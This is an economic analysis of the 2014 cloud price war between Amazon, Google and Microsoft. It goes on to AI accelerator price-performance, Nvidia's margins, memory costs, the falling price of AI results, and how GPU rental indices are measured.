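The remaining explanation is that companies accept low prices now to win customers who will later find it expensive to leave. Economists call the initial discount penetration pricing and the expense of leaving a switching cost. Paul Klemperer developed much of the theory in the 1980s. If a customer would lose *s* cents per hour of later use by moving elsewhere, the provider can later charge *s* cents more than its full cost *c*. Competition for new customers can then push the initial price down to

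initial price = *c* − *g* × *s* ÷ (1 + *r*)

where *g* is the customer's later usage as a multiple of today's, and *r* is the provider's cost of capital over the period between. With a full cost of 8 cents, a switching cost of 2 cents, usage that triples and a cost of capital of 10%, the provider could start at about 2.5 cents and still break even. The discount is large because the customer's usage grows so much.

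The formula assumes that the provider can charge new and existing customers different prices, but Amazon's cuts applied automatically to everyone. A company with a billion dollars of quarterly sales gives up far more by cutting list prices than a challenger with few customers does, so the theory predicts that the challenger will cut first.

| Explanation | Who cuts first | Products it cuts | Margins | Utilisation | Investment |
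|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | The provider whose costs fall fastest | Those with the largest savings | Steady | No change | Continues |
| New rivals | The challenger | The most profitable | Fall and stay lower | Little change | Continues |
| Overcapacity | The provider with the most idle machines | Those standing idle | Fall, then recover as machines fill | Low, then rising | Slows |
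| Switching costs | The challenger | Those that are hardest to leave | Low, then higher | Little change | Rises ahead of demand |

### How much of the cut could hardware explain?

Google's own figures allow a rough estimate of the gap between cloud prices and costs in 2014. If prices matched costs in 2009 and then fell by 8% a year, they had reached 66% of their 2009 level by 2014. Over the same period, hardware costs would have fallen to 33% of their 2009 level at 20% a year, or to 17% at 30% a year. The table shows the price cut that would have brought prices back into line with costs, assuming that all other costs stayed the same.

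| Hardware's share of costs in 2009 | Hardware gets 20% cheaper a year | Hardware gets 30% cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 74% |
| 75% | 25% | 43% |
| 50% | No cut | 11% |

Falling hardware costs could explain Google's 32% cut in compute prices only if hardware made up between about two thirds and four fifths of its costs. That share is possible but high for a service that also has to pay for buildings, power and staff. According to AIwire (2014), Hölzle accepted that cloud prices and hardware costs should not follow identical trends, because running a cloud involves maintenance costs, but said the trends should be closer.

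Cheaper hardware also does not explain the timing. Amazon cut its storage prices by at most 22% in February and then by an average of 51% in April, and its costs cannot have halved in two months. Amazon does not seem to have been saving up price cuts for its conference on 26 March, because it announced the February cut without waiting for the conference and had little reason to make a small cut first if it already planned to halve prices in April. Cheaper hardware probably gave the companies room to cut prices, and Google's announcement prompted Amazon to do so.

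### What margins and products suggest

Amazon's margin fell by two thirds in a single quarter, which is hard to explain if the company was passing on savings it had already made. At the time, IamOnDemand's *50% on S3?* drew the same conclusion from the size of the cuts, and argued that Amazon could not have halved its storage prices so suddenly unless its margins had been high. Morris's *Are cloud price reductions sustainable?* made a similar point about Amazon's description of its cloud as a low-margin business.

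However, a company with idle machines might also halve its prices, even if it then failed to recover what it had paid for them. Amazon's accounts are some evidence that this did not happen. In its worst quarter, AWS still made an operating profit of $77 million after depreciation, the yearly share of the cost of machines already bought. Its prices across the business as a whole were therefore still well above running costs.

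That profit was small, though, and it doesn't account for stock-based pay, which came to $321 million across all of Amazon in the first quarter of 2014. If AWS accounted for 25% of a similar sum in the second quarter, its profit would disappear. Operating income also leaves out the return that investors expect on their capital. AWS may well have failed to cover its full costs for two quarters, as in the middle row of the invented example.

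The choice of which prices to cut is also evidence against a temporary glut. All three companies cut storage more than compute. A provider with too many machines this year would rather rent out compute, which it can reprice or withdraw when demand recovers, than fill its disks with data that customers may keep for years. Google also cut compute by the same percentage everywhere, although idle machines would probably have been concentrated in particular regions or machine models.

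Deep cuts to storage prices make more sense if the companies wanted customers to stay. A customer with a lot of data in one cloud has to pay to move it out, and tends to rent computing power there too. Neither Google's nor Amazon's list of cuts in March included the charge for sending data out, though Amazon reduced some of those charges in December. Google's largest cut was on BigQuery, which only Google sells, so customers who leave have to rebuild any reports they built on it.

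Google promised "no lock-in" and gave discounts without a contract. Hölzle said its on-demand price was now below what most rivals charged customers who committed for three years. But a customer without a contract can still face a large bill for moving data and rewriting software, so Google's promise does not rule out the switching-cost explanation.

A simpler reason for the storage cuts is that storage had the highest margins. Before April, Amazon's smallest storage customers paid about twice as much per gigabyte as its largest ones. Afterwards they paid 9% more than the largest. Ordinary price competition would cut the most overpriced rates the most. The same cuts would suit a company that wanted to attract small customers while they were still growing, so the pattern doesn't show which motive was stronger.

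### Why build more if machines stand idle?

The companies kept building throughout the price war. Byrne and colleagues found that capital spending by the largest cloud companies rose by 21% a year from 2010 to 2015, to about $50 billion. Amazon took on $4.2 billion of equipment under capital leases, a way of buying in instalments, in the year to March 2015, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. The lease figures cover the whole company, including its warehouses, but they give no sign that Amazon had idle servers.

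This is weaker evidence against overcapacity than it seems, because demand was growing so fast. With usage growing 90% a year, a provider with 20% more machines than it needed would have filled them in less than four months. A new data centre takes longer than that to build, so the provider had to keep building even during a glut. A provider can also need new machines in one region while it has too many old ones in another.

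A four-month surplus might have started a price war, but it cannot explain why prices stayed low for years afterwards unless the companies repeatedly built too much.

Idle machines are also a normal part of on-demand rental. *Economics of Resilient Cloud Services* (2016) explains that Amazon and Google had to keep enough machines for their customers' busiest periods, and that most of this extra capacity stood idle most of the time. If customers use 1,000 machines at the peak and 600 on average, two fifths of the fleet is idle on average. But a general price cut would raise demand at the peak too, and the provider would have to buy more machines. It can profit from the idle hours only by selling them separately, on terms that let it take the machines back when demand rises.

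Morris wondered whether the companies were cutting prices to build a market that would justify their spending to investors. If so, they were trying to fill machines they planned to buy. That would be consistent with what happened in 2014, when prices fell while investment rose.

Monthly figures on the number of idle machines in each region would test most of this directly, but the providers did not publish them.

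### Did spot prices reveal spare capacity?

Amazon published the price of its spare capacity. Under its original spot system, customers bid the most they would pay, and their machines ran as long as that bid was above the current spot price. If bids set the price, a fall in spot prices would be a sign that more machines were idle or that fewer customers wanted them.

In *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013) used price histories to try to work out how Amazon set spot prices, because the company did not disclose its method. They concluded that supply and bids usually did not determine the price, and that Amazon probably used an algorithm to vary a hidden reserve price, the minimum at which it would rent out a machine. Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda later told DCD that 98% of the price records from the service's first two years fitted this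 account (*Amazon's spotty pricing*).

*Spot Pricing in the Cloud Ecosystem* (2017) notes one reason for suspicion, which was that prices for different machines in different regions followed nearly identical patterns. Separate markets with different customers would be unlikely to move together so closely. *A Framework for Allocating Server Time to Spot and On-demand Services* (2019) describes the suspected algorithm, which starts at the bottom of a fixed price range and calculates each new price from the previous price and the previous change, without leaving the range. The resulting prices would look like those of a market responding to demand.

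When a seller sets a reserve price, spot prices can show a shortage but not how much capacity is idle. Suppose Amazon has 100 spare machines and will not accept less than 3 cents an hour for each. The price is 3 cents whether customers bid at least that much for 90 machines, leaving 10 idle, or for only 10, leaving 90 idle. Bids push the price up only when customers want more than 100 machines.

The reserve price is also weak evidence against a severe glut. Amazon left some machines idle rather than rent them for whatever customers offered, perhaps because very cheap spot machines would have drawn customers away from on-demand rental. Companies in a severe glut would find that hard to keep up. But Amazon's running costs are not public, so the minimum may have been only slightly above them.

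Not all researchers accept this account. *Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing* (Wolski, Krintz and colleagues, 2018) says that the spot price balanced supply and demand before November 2017. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues also published their work before the price war, so Amazon could have changed its method by 2014. Either way, a fall in spot prices in early 2014 would not have been reliable evidence of overcapacity.

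In November 2017 Amazon stopped requiring bids and began to adjust spot prices gradually, in line with longer-term supply and demand. According to AWS, customers could still set a maximum price, which defaulted to the on-demand price. *Deconstructing the 2017 Changes to AWS Spot Market Pricing* (Baughman, Caton and colleagues, 2019) compared prices under the two systems and still had to consider artificial manipulation as well as supply and demand. Spot prices after the change are therefore no easier to use as a measure of idle machines.

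### Why the cuts slowed after 2014

Google cut compute prices by about another 10% in October and again cited Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing power, in *Announcing across-the-board price cuts on Compute Engine* (2014). A 10% cut every six months would have lowered prices by 19% a year, close to the hardware trend that Hölzle had described. The other companies did not cut prices that fast. Channel Futures' *Cloud Price Index Falls After Google Price Cuts, Amazon Restructuring* (2014) reported that 451 Research's price index fell by only 1.32% in the eight weeks to December. In January 2016 Amazon cut the price of some machines by 5%.

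Amazon's cuts also became less frequent. Redmond Channel Partner counted 19 in the six years to March 2012, and AWS had reached its 42nd by March 2014. *Why Cloud Vendors Aren't Talking So Much About Price Cuts Anymore* (Darrow, 2016) gives a total of about 52 by September 2016, based on a quick tally. Amazon therefore cut prices roughly once every four months at first, once a month in the two years before the price war, and once every three months afterwards. The counts are approximate and don't reflect the size of each cut, but the increase in frequency began around the time Microsoft started to match Amazon's prices.

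The slowdown in price cuts counts against the hardware explanation. If providers simply passed on savings, prices should have followed costs after 2014 too. *The Era of Cloud Price Discounts Is Fading* (Darrow, 2016) reports that analysts at Deutsche Bank instead expected costs to keep falling while price cuts eased, which would improve margins. Slower hardware progress could explain the slowdown for compute, since the 7% a year that Steinert and colleagues estimated for server processors after 2017 is far below Hölzle's 20% to 30%. It doesn't explain the slowdown for storage, because disks kept getting cheaper while Amazon's list price stayed the same after 2016.

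Price matching is a better explanation. A company that cuts its prices by 30% needs 43% more usage to keep its revenue the same. It can win much of that usage from rivals if they take a year to respond, but if they respond within days, nearly all of it has to come from new cloud users or from existing customers who use more. By April 2014 every company had seen how quickly the others would follow, so they had less to gain from another large cut. Google's first cut could still have made sense, because Google had few existing customers and needed to be noticed.

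*Cloud Cost Cuts Simmer Down* (Darrow, 2016) reports that Scott Guthrie, who ran Microsoft's cloud business, was asked in 2014 whether the three companies would go on cutting prices indefinitely. He replied, "That's the way I'm modeling it." Two years later he said that Microsoft was mostly not competing on price. Jassy, by contrast, still insisted in late 2015 that prices would continue to fall, according to the same article.

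Some of the competition shifted from list prices to discounts. 451 Research found that the average discount in its survey rose from 29% to 38% in late 2017, as Google, Microsoft and Oracle gave larger rewards for loyalty. If list prices were unchanged, a customer on the average discount would have paid 13% less. List prices therefore make the slowdown in price cuts look greater than it was for customers who were willing to commit themselves.

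Discounts of this kind fit the switching-cost explanation well, since they pay customers to stay. Lydia Leong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Darrow that Microsoft's customers could face significant price increases when their introductory offers ended, which also fits. Among the sources from these years, her remark comes closest to direct evidence of low prices now and higher prices later. But it concerns promotional offers, and Amazon did not raise its list prices for storage or compute after the price war. If Amazon profited from customers who could not easily leave, it did so by keeping savings that it might otherwise have passed on.

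### Which explanations survive

Rivalry is the best-supported cause of the price cuts in March and April 2014. Google, the challenger, cut first, Amazon, the market leader, responded within a day, and Amazon's margin fell sharply. Cheaper hardware made cuts of that size affordable but does not explain why three companies made them in the same week. Amazon's accounts are consistent with a mild, short glut, but not with a severe one that pushed prices close to running costs. In the six months after the second quarter, AWS's sales grew by 41% while its expenses grew by 27%. This could have happened because customers were filling idle machines, because new machines were cheaper, or because the same staff could run more of them.

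Public data also cannot separate plain price competition from an effort to win customers who would be costly to lose. In either case, the challenger would cut first, storage prices would fall furthest and margins would drop. An outsider could tell the two apart only by knowing how many customers left each year and what the remaining ones paid under their private contracts. The accounts show only that AWS's margin had recovered to 17% by the end of 2014, still below the 23% it had earned before the price war.

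## What a dollar of accelerator hardware buys

Most of the money companies spend on accelerators goes to Nvidia. For the three months to October 2026, Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, an operating margin of 67%, compared with the 23% AWS earned before the 2014 price war. Even so, the average accelerator sold at the end of 2025 did about two and a half times as much computation per dollar as the average one sold at the start of 2023.

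### How Epoch AI measures price-performance

That comparison comes from a 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, which covers 24 accelerators. For each quarter, it divides the performance of all the accelerators sold by the money that buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar in quarter *Q* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*TPP*<sub>*i*</sub> × *units*<sub>*i,Q*</sub>) ÷ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*price*<sub>*i*</sub> × *units*<sub>*i,Q*</sub>)

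- *TPP*<sub>*i*</sub>, or total processing performance, is the peak number of operations chip *i* can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that can do 1,000 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 2,000 on 8-bit numbers, scores 16,000 either way.
- *units*<sub>*i,Q*</sub> is the number of those chips sold in the quarter.
- *price*<sub>*i*</sub> is a representative purchase price for the chip alone, without the server around it.

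Epoch AI then converts all spending into 2025 dollars with the US consumer price index. The table shows the calculation for the last quarter of 2025. An H100 at its 2025 price has a performance per dollar of 1, so the last column shows how many billions of dollars of H100s would supply the same computing power.

| Chip | Spending (billions) | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|
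| H100 and H200 | $0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| GB200 | $15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| GB300 | $32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | $1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| Others | $9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| All | $60.12 | 2.32 | 139.8 |

Dividing 139.8 by 60.12 gives 2.32. A simple average of the six rows would be almost 3, because it would give Google's and Amazon's chips the same weight as the GB300, even though buyers spent more than ten times as much on the GB300 as on Google's and Amazon's chips combined.

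The inputs are estimates because Nvidia does not publish its sales of each chip. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates these sales by dividing Nvidia's revenue among the company's chip models. In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for sales volumes, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

### A jump in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, based on an exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. But it grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

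| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | $3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | $26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | $38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | $42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | $60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

The growth rate depends on how it is calculated. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year. Extending the 6% trend from mid-2024 would have given a forecast of about 1.06 for the end of 2025, less than half the actual figure. Extending the later pace would also have been risky, because the average rose by only 2.5% in the last quarter of 2025, when Blackwell chips already accounted for most of the spending. As with Amazon's virtual machines in 2014, most of the gain came when a new generation replaced an old one.

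Price cuts on existing chips contributed little. By Epoch AI's estimates, the H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 13% in two years. Adjusted for inflation, its performance per dollar rose by 25% between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, but about a third of that increase came from the inflation adjustment. Epoch AI uses a single price for every other chip throughout, so its measure would miss any later discounts.

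A GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much. Over nine years, that gain also averages about 49% a year. In 2022 Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated a slower gain of 32% a year, which doubles performance per dollar every 2.5 years. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) repeated their estimate.

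### Peak specifications and real work

All these figures use the peak performance in each chip's specifications, and the choice of specification can make a large difference. Nvidia rates both the GB300 and the GB200 at about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. For 4-bit operations, it rates the GB300 at 15,000 trillion per second and the GB200 at 10,000 trillion. Epoch AI's figures imply that the GB300 has about one and a half times the performance of the GB200, so they evidently use the 4-bit rating.

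Epoch AI notes that the choice of number format seldom matters, because a chip usually performs twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. The GB300 is an exception because it performs three times as many. For a customer whose software needs 8-bit numbers, the GB300 would score about 1.55 instead of 2.33, slightly worse than the cheaper GB200. Recalculating the whole series for 8-bit numbers lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. That is still within Epoch AI's interval, but it removes any improvement between the third and fourth quarters of 2025.

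Measured performance can also improve by much more than the specifications suggest. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) compared how quickly different accelerators generate text with open language models. The best GB300 setup generated about 17 times as much text per GPU as the best H100 setup when both used 8-bit numbers, and 32 times as much when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. They estimate that owning a GB300 costs about 70% more than owning an H100. The GB300 therefore generated 10 to 19 times as much text per dollar in these tests, while the specifications imply a factor of 2.3.

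Much of the difference probably comes from memory and networking, which the peak figures leave out. Nvidia links 72 GB300s so closely that they can share the work of running one large model. A customer with a small model would probably gain less from the newest systems.

Better software also gets more output from a chip for the same purchase price. Nishball and colleagues found that one B300 generated about 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second with basic software and about 14,000 after three improvements: spreading the parts of a model over many chips, using separate chips for reading prompts and for writing answers, and predicting several tokens at once.

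The gap makes it hard to compare Nvidia's chips with custom chips, which companies such as Google and Amazon design mainly for their own data centres. Google's TPU v6e has two and a half times the rated performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but how much of that a customer gets depends on how well their software runs on the TPU.

### Two kinds of price in one average

Epoch AI also has to use different kinds of price for different chips. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, it uses the price outside customers pay, which includes the designer's margin. Google and Amazon had sold hardly any of their chips by the end of 2025, so Epoch AI estimates what each company pays its manufacturing partners, such as Broadcom in Google's case. These estimates are close to the cost of production, so they make the chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

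The effect on the average is small because Trainium2 and the TPU v6e accounted for only 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025, although they supplied 11% of the computing power. If both had cost twice as much, the average would have been 2.22 instead of 2.32. Doubling the cost of Google's other TPUs as well, which the table includes under "Others", would lower it a little further. The effect on comparisons between chips is much larger.

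Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs but before research and other overheads, was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026. At a gross margin of *m*, the price is 1 ÷ (1 − *m*) times the production cost, so Nvidia charges about four times what its products cost to make. The next table shows what a GB300 would offer at other margins, assuming that its production cost stays the same and that its current margin equals Nvidia's overall margin, rounded to 75%.

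| Gross margin | Price as a multiple of production cost | GB300 performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 0% | 1.0 | 9.3 |

If Nvidia sold the GB300 at a 50% margin, it would score slightly higher than Trainium2, which scores 4.4, and at cost it would score more than 50% higher than the TPU v6e. Google and Amazon seem to save money mainly by not paying Nvidia's margin, and there is little sign that their chips do more work per dollar of production cost. Customers who rent a TPU or a Trainium get only part of this saving, because Google and Amazon add their own margins.

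Epoch AI's estimates of component costs support a margin of this size. It estimates that the parts in chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost about $52 billion in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion that year on the accelerators in Epoch AI's price-performance series, so parts came to about 27% of the purchase price. This share is approximate because the $196 billion also includes some Chinese chips.

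### Nvidia's share of the market

Nvidia had sold about half of all AI accelerators by the end of 2025, and its chips supplied over 66% of the computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia received about 79% of the money spent on accelerators in 2025, partly because its prices include a margin that the figures for Google and Amazon exclude.

Google shipped the second-largest number of chips. It also owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to its TPUs. Amazon, AMD and Huawei had smaller but growing shares, with Huawei at about 6% of chips in 2025. An analyst on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic are designing their own chips.

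Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, replied that many of the rival chips only run AI models for a single cloud or service, while customers can use Nvidia's for every stage of AI work in any cloud. He also argued that about half of Nvidia's business comes from customers who don't want to design chips, such as neoclouds, governments and ordinary companies. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that sales to that group almost tripled in a year, reaching $47.5 billion, or 44% of data-centre revenue, in the quarter to October.

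Huang had an interest in making this argument, but some of Nvidia's rivals are also large customers. Amazon agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between mid-2026 and mid-2028, even though it has its own Trainium chips. This could mean that its customers insist on Nvidia, or that Amazon cannot get enough Trainium chips made.

### What could shrink the margin or preserve it

Competition has so far done little to reduce Nvidia's margin, which was 1.4 percentage points higher in the quarter to October 2026 than a year earlier. Nvidia expects the margin to fall to 71% or 72% in the following quarter because memory has become much more expensive. It then expects the margin to settle at 72% to 73% in the fiscal year to January 2028, once price increases take effect.

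Nvidia's percentage margin can fall even if its profit on each chip stays the same. Suppose a product sells for $100 and costs $25 to make. If the cost rises by $4 and Nvidia raises the price by $4, it still earns $75, but its margin falls from 75% to 72%. So the forecast is consistent with Nvidia passing all of its extra cost on to customers.

Nishball and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that Nvidia could raise the price of a Vera Rubin server by about 40% and its customers would still pay less per operation than the trend across earlier chips implied. Vera Rubin is the generation after Blackwell, and Nvidia began to ship it in August. They suggest that Nvidia did not charge more because it was wary of antitrust regulators and did not want to push customers towards other chips. If they are right, the threat of competition was already limiting Nvidia's prices before rivals took much of its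 business.

Nvidia can also raise prices in less visible ways. It charges most customers similar prices for GPUs, but Nishball and colleagues found that a neocloud might pay twice as much as a hyperscaler for the same network switch. In their example, a neocloud's networking costs are 94% higher, which adds 10% to the capital cost of its whole system.

It is unclear how much more performance a dollar will buy with Rubin. In May, Nishball and colleagues put the capital cost of a Rubin system at $38.10 per watt, compared with $37.40 for a GB300 system, while performance per watt more than doubled. This implies that performance per dollar will at least nearly double. In August, however, Nvidia put its potential revenue per gigawatt at $40 billion for Rubin, up from $25 billion for Blackwell. If performance per watt doubles and Nvidia's revenue per watt rises by 60%, performance per dollar rises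 by only 25%. Nvidia's figure includes extra processors and networking that not every customer will buy, so the price of comparable equipment will probably rise by less. Nvidia also advertises a 35-fold fall in the cost of generating text, but it can choose the workload that most favors its product.

Competition could reduce Nvidia's margin. Google and Broadcom began selling TPUs to outside customers in 2026, which gives large AI companies an alternative they can own, and better software for custom chips would make switching easier. A fall in demand would probably reduce the margin more. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. While accelerators are scarce, these commitments help Nvidia get parts that its rivals also want. In a glut, Nvidia would still have to pay for those parts, which would give it a strong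 reason to cut prices.

Nvidia also supports its customers in ways that are not reflected in its gross margin. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories, and it guarantees some of the revenue or debt behind new data centres. A guarantee can make an expensive chip affordable without changing its price. If the customer later fails to pay, Nvidia bears part of the loss, which makes the sale less profitable than it first appeared.

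### Memory in the cost of a chip

High-bandwidth memory is the largest part of an accelerator's production cost, and its share is growing. Epoch AI estimates the following shares for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

| Component | Q1 2024 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 52% | 63% |
| Logic (the processor itself) | 14% | 13% |
| Packaging (joining processor and memory) | 19% | 15% |
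| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

If only memory's cost is uncertain, the range is 48% to 56% for the earlier quarter and 60% to 67% for the later one. If every component's cost is at the least favourable end of its range, the two ranges overlap, so the increase is likely but not certain. The figures cover only the accelerator, not the rest of the server.

The share rose partly because chips have more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Total spending on components rose by about $30 billion from 2024 to 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of that.

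With parts at a quarter of the purchase price and memory at 63% of the parts, memory makes up about 16% of what a buyer pays. The effect of a doubling in its price depends on how Nvidia responds:

| Nvidia's response | Change in chip price | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price unchanged | None | 59% |
| Passes on the extra cost | +16% | 65% |
| Keeps its percentage margin | +63% | 75% |

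Nishball and colleagues report that memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026. Nvidia's costs cannot have risen nearly that fast, since it expects its margin to fall by only three or four percentage points. It probably pays less than the market price under long-term agreements, and the price of high-bandwidth memory may have risen more slowly than that of other kinds. As those agreements expire, Nvidia and its customers could pay more of the increase. Higher memory prices could then make accelerators more expensive for several years, even if competition reduced Nvidia's margin.

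### The falling price of an AI result

Cheaper hardware explains only part of the fall in the price of finished AI tasks. In *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effects of cheaper hardware, stronger competition and better algorithms. They worked out what it cost to run language models on three tests between April 2024 and late 2025, by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer. For each test they then estimated this regression:

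ln *C*<sub>*i,t*</sub> = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub> ln[*S*<sub>*i*</sub> ÷ (1 − *S*<sub>*i*</sub>)] + *β*<sub>2</sub> *t* + *ε*<sub>*i,t*</sub>

*C* is the cost of running model *i* on the whole test at time *t*, and *S* is its score as a fraction between 0 and 1. The coefficient *β*<sub>2</sub> measures how the cost changes over time for a given score. If *t* is in years and *β*<sub>2</sub> is −1.67, for example, the cost falls by a factor of *e*<sup>1.67</sup>, or 5.3, each year.

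To account for competition, they repeated the regression with open-weight models only. Any company can download and run these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of computing. If prices fell faster across all models than across open-weight ones, that would suggest that the owners of closed models had cut their margins. Finally, they assumed that hardware costs fell by 30% a year and multiplied the remaining reduction by 0.7.

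| Test | Yearly fall, all models (90% interval) | Yearly fall, open-weight models (90% interval) | Open-weight fall after removing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2-fold |
| Mathematics (mock AIME) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3-fold |
| Software (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models | Not available |

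They attribute the remaining threefold fall to better algorithms. This estimate does not depend much on the hardware figure. Using Epoch AI's newer growth rate of 49% a year would reduce the 4.6-fold fall for open-weight models on the science test to 3.1-fold. Accelerators bought in 2025 were 91% better per dollar than those bought in 2024, and using that figure would leave a 2.4-fold fall. However, companies were still running many older chips, and some rented chips instead of buying them.

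The estimate for competition is much weaker. The price for all models fell 1.15 times as fast as the price for open-weight models on the science test, and 2.5 times as fast on the mathematics test. The intervals are wide enough that either difference could be due to chance. Closed models may also have improved faster for technical reasons, which the method would count as an effect of competition.

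The estimated fall in price also depends on which models are counted. The table includes only models that improved on earlier ones in score or price. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the price on the science test fell just 1.2-fold a year, and the interval included no fall at all. Customers who always switch to the best-value model therefore save far more than the average model's price suggests.

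In a September 2026 estimate for Epoch AI, Roodman put the yearly fall at thirteenfold. That is just above the interval for the science test and well within the one for mathematics, although the methods differ. A 49% annual improvement in hardware would account for only about a sixth of that fall on a logarithmic scale.

Neither average is a good guide to the price of a particular result. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores on a science test and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Roodman and Bye report a fall equivalent to at least 80-fold a year for a score of 75% on a similar test.

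Although a given result has become cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a model on these tests stayed the same or rose, because newer models are larger and generate more text before they answer. For some models, a single run of the software test cost thousands of dollars. Customers used much of the saving to get better answers, so demand for accelerators could keep growing even as each result needed less computation.

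## The fall in H100 rents from 2023 to October 2025, and how rents are measured

The purchase price of an H100 fell by about 13% between 2023 and 2025, but rents fell much further. The fall in rents ranges from 43% to 79% depending on which rents one compares, because providers charge very different amounts for the same chip.

### Three parts of the rental market

SemiAnalysis divides the market by how long the customer commits to pay.

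| Length of rental | Typical customers | How the price is set |
|---|---|---|
| Under three months, including on-demand and spot | Anyone who needs capacity quickly or briefly | Mostly posted prices that seldom change |
| Three months to about three years | Smaller AI laboratories and other AI companies | Private negotiation |
| Four to five years | Large AI laboratories, sometimes through a hyperscaler | Private negotiation over a whole cluster |

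Neoclouds generally prefer long contracts, because a lender will finance a cluster more cheaply if a reliable tenant has already agreed to pay for it. Some hyperscalers sign such a contract, pass the capacity on to an AI laboratory, and take a share of the revenue in return for backing the deal with their credit rating. SemiAnalysis considers the price of a one-year contract the most sensitive sign of a tightening market, because it reflects what ordinary customers will pay after the large laboratories have taken the capacity they want.

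Outsiders can see posted prices but not negotiated ones, which account for most of the spending. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, describes compute pricing as fragmented and opaque for this reason.

Short contracts can cost several times as much as long ones. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared what data-centre companies earned per megawatt in October 2026. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year per megawatt, while five-year contracts with various companies brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Differences in chips and signing dates probably explain part of the gap.

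### How index publishers measure rents

The easiest way to measure rents is to collect posted prices. *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft set of rules from CF Benchmarks, specifies an index of on-demand prices collected every hour from 15 providers, excluding the hyperscalers. Every listing counts equally, except that no provider may have more than 25% of the total weight.

The draft also has a rule to guard against errors, but the rule could hide real price changes, such as the start of a price war. If a provider's average price moves by more than 33% between readings, the index drops that provider until its price is within 30% of the panel's median. Suppose a provider cuts its price by 40%, from $4.00 to $2.40, while the median of the others is $3.50. The index drops the provider, and because its new price is 31% below the median, it stays out until its rivals cut their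 prices too.

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) takes the median price at each provider and then the median of those medians, so a provider with one listing counts as much as one with fifty. The index includes hyperscalers and combines different versions of the same chip. In early November 2026 its listings for an H200 ranged from $2.09 an hour at Beam, a small provider, to $13.78 at Microsoft.

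A change in the mix of products can also distort such an index. Sarı's median for the newest group of chips, which consists of the B200, the B300, AMD's MI300X and Nvidia's RTX 5090, rose 157%, from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Probably only the MI300X was widely available to rent at the start. If the $2.12 was the price of an MI300X, that chip's rent rose by only 38%, to $2.92, and most of the median's increase came from adding more expensive chips.

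Other publishers record what customers pay. Ornn, which publishes a compute price index, told Chowdhry (2026) that it uses only completed transactions (*Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). This method excludes asking prices that no customer accepts, but it also misses any deals the publisher doesn't hear about.

SemiAnalysis gets closest to the contract market by surveying more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month. It reports the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles and checks it against recorded transactions. Outsiders can't repeat the survey, and a monthly range may miss quick changes.

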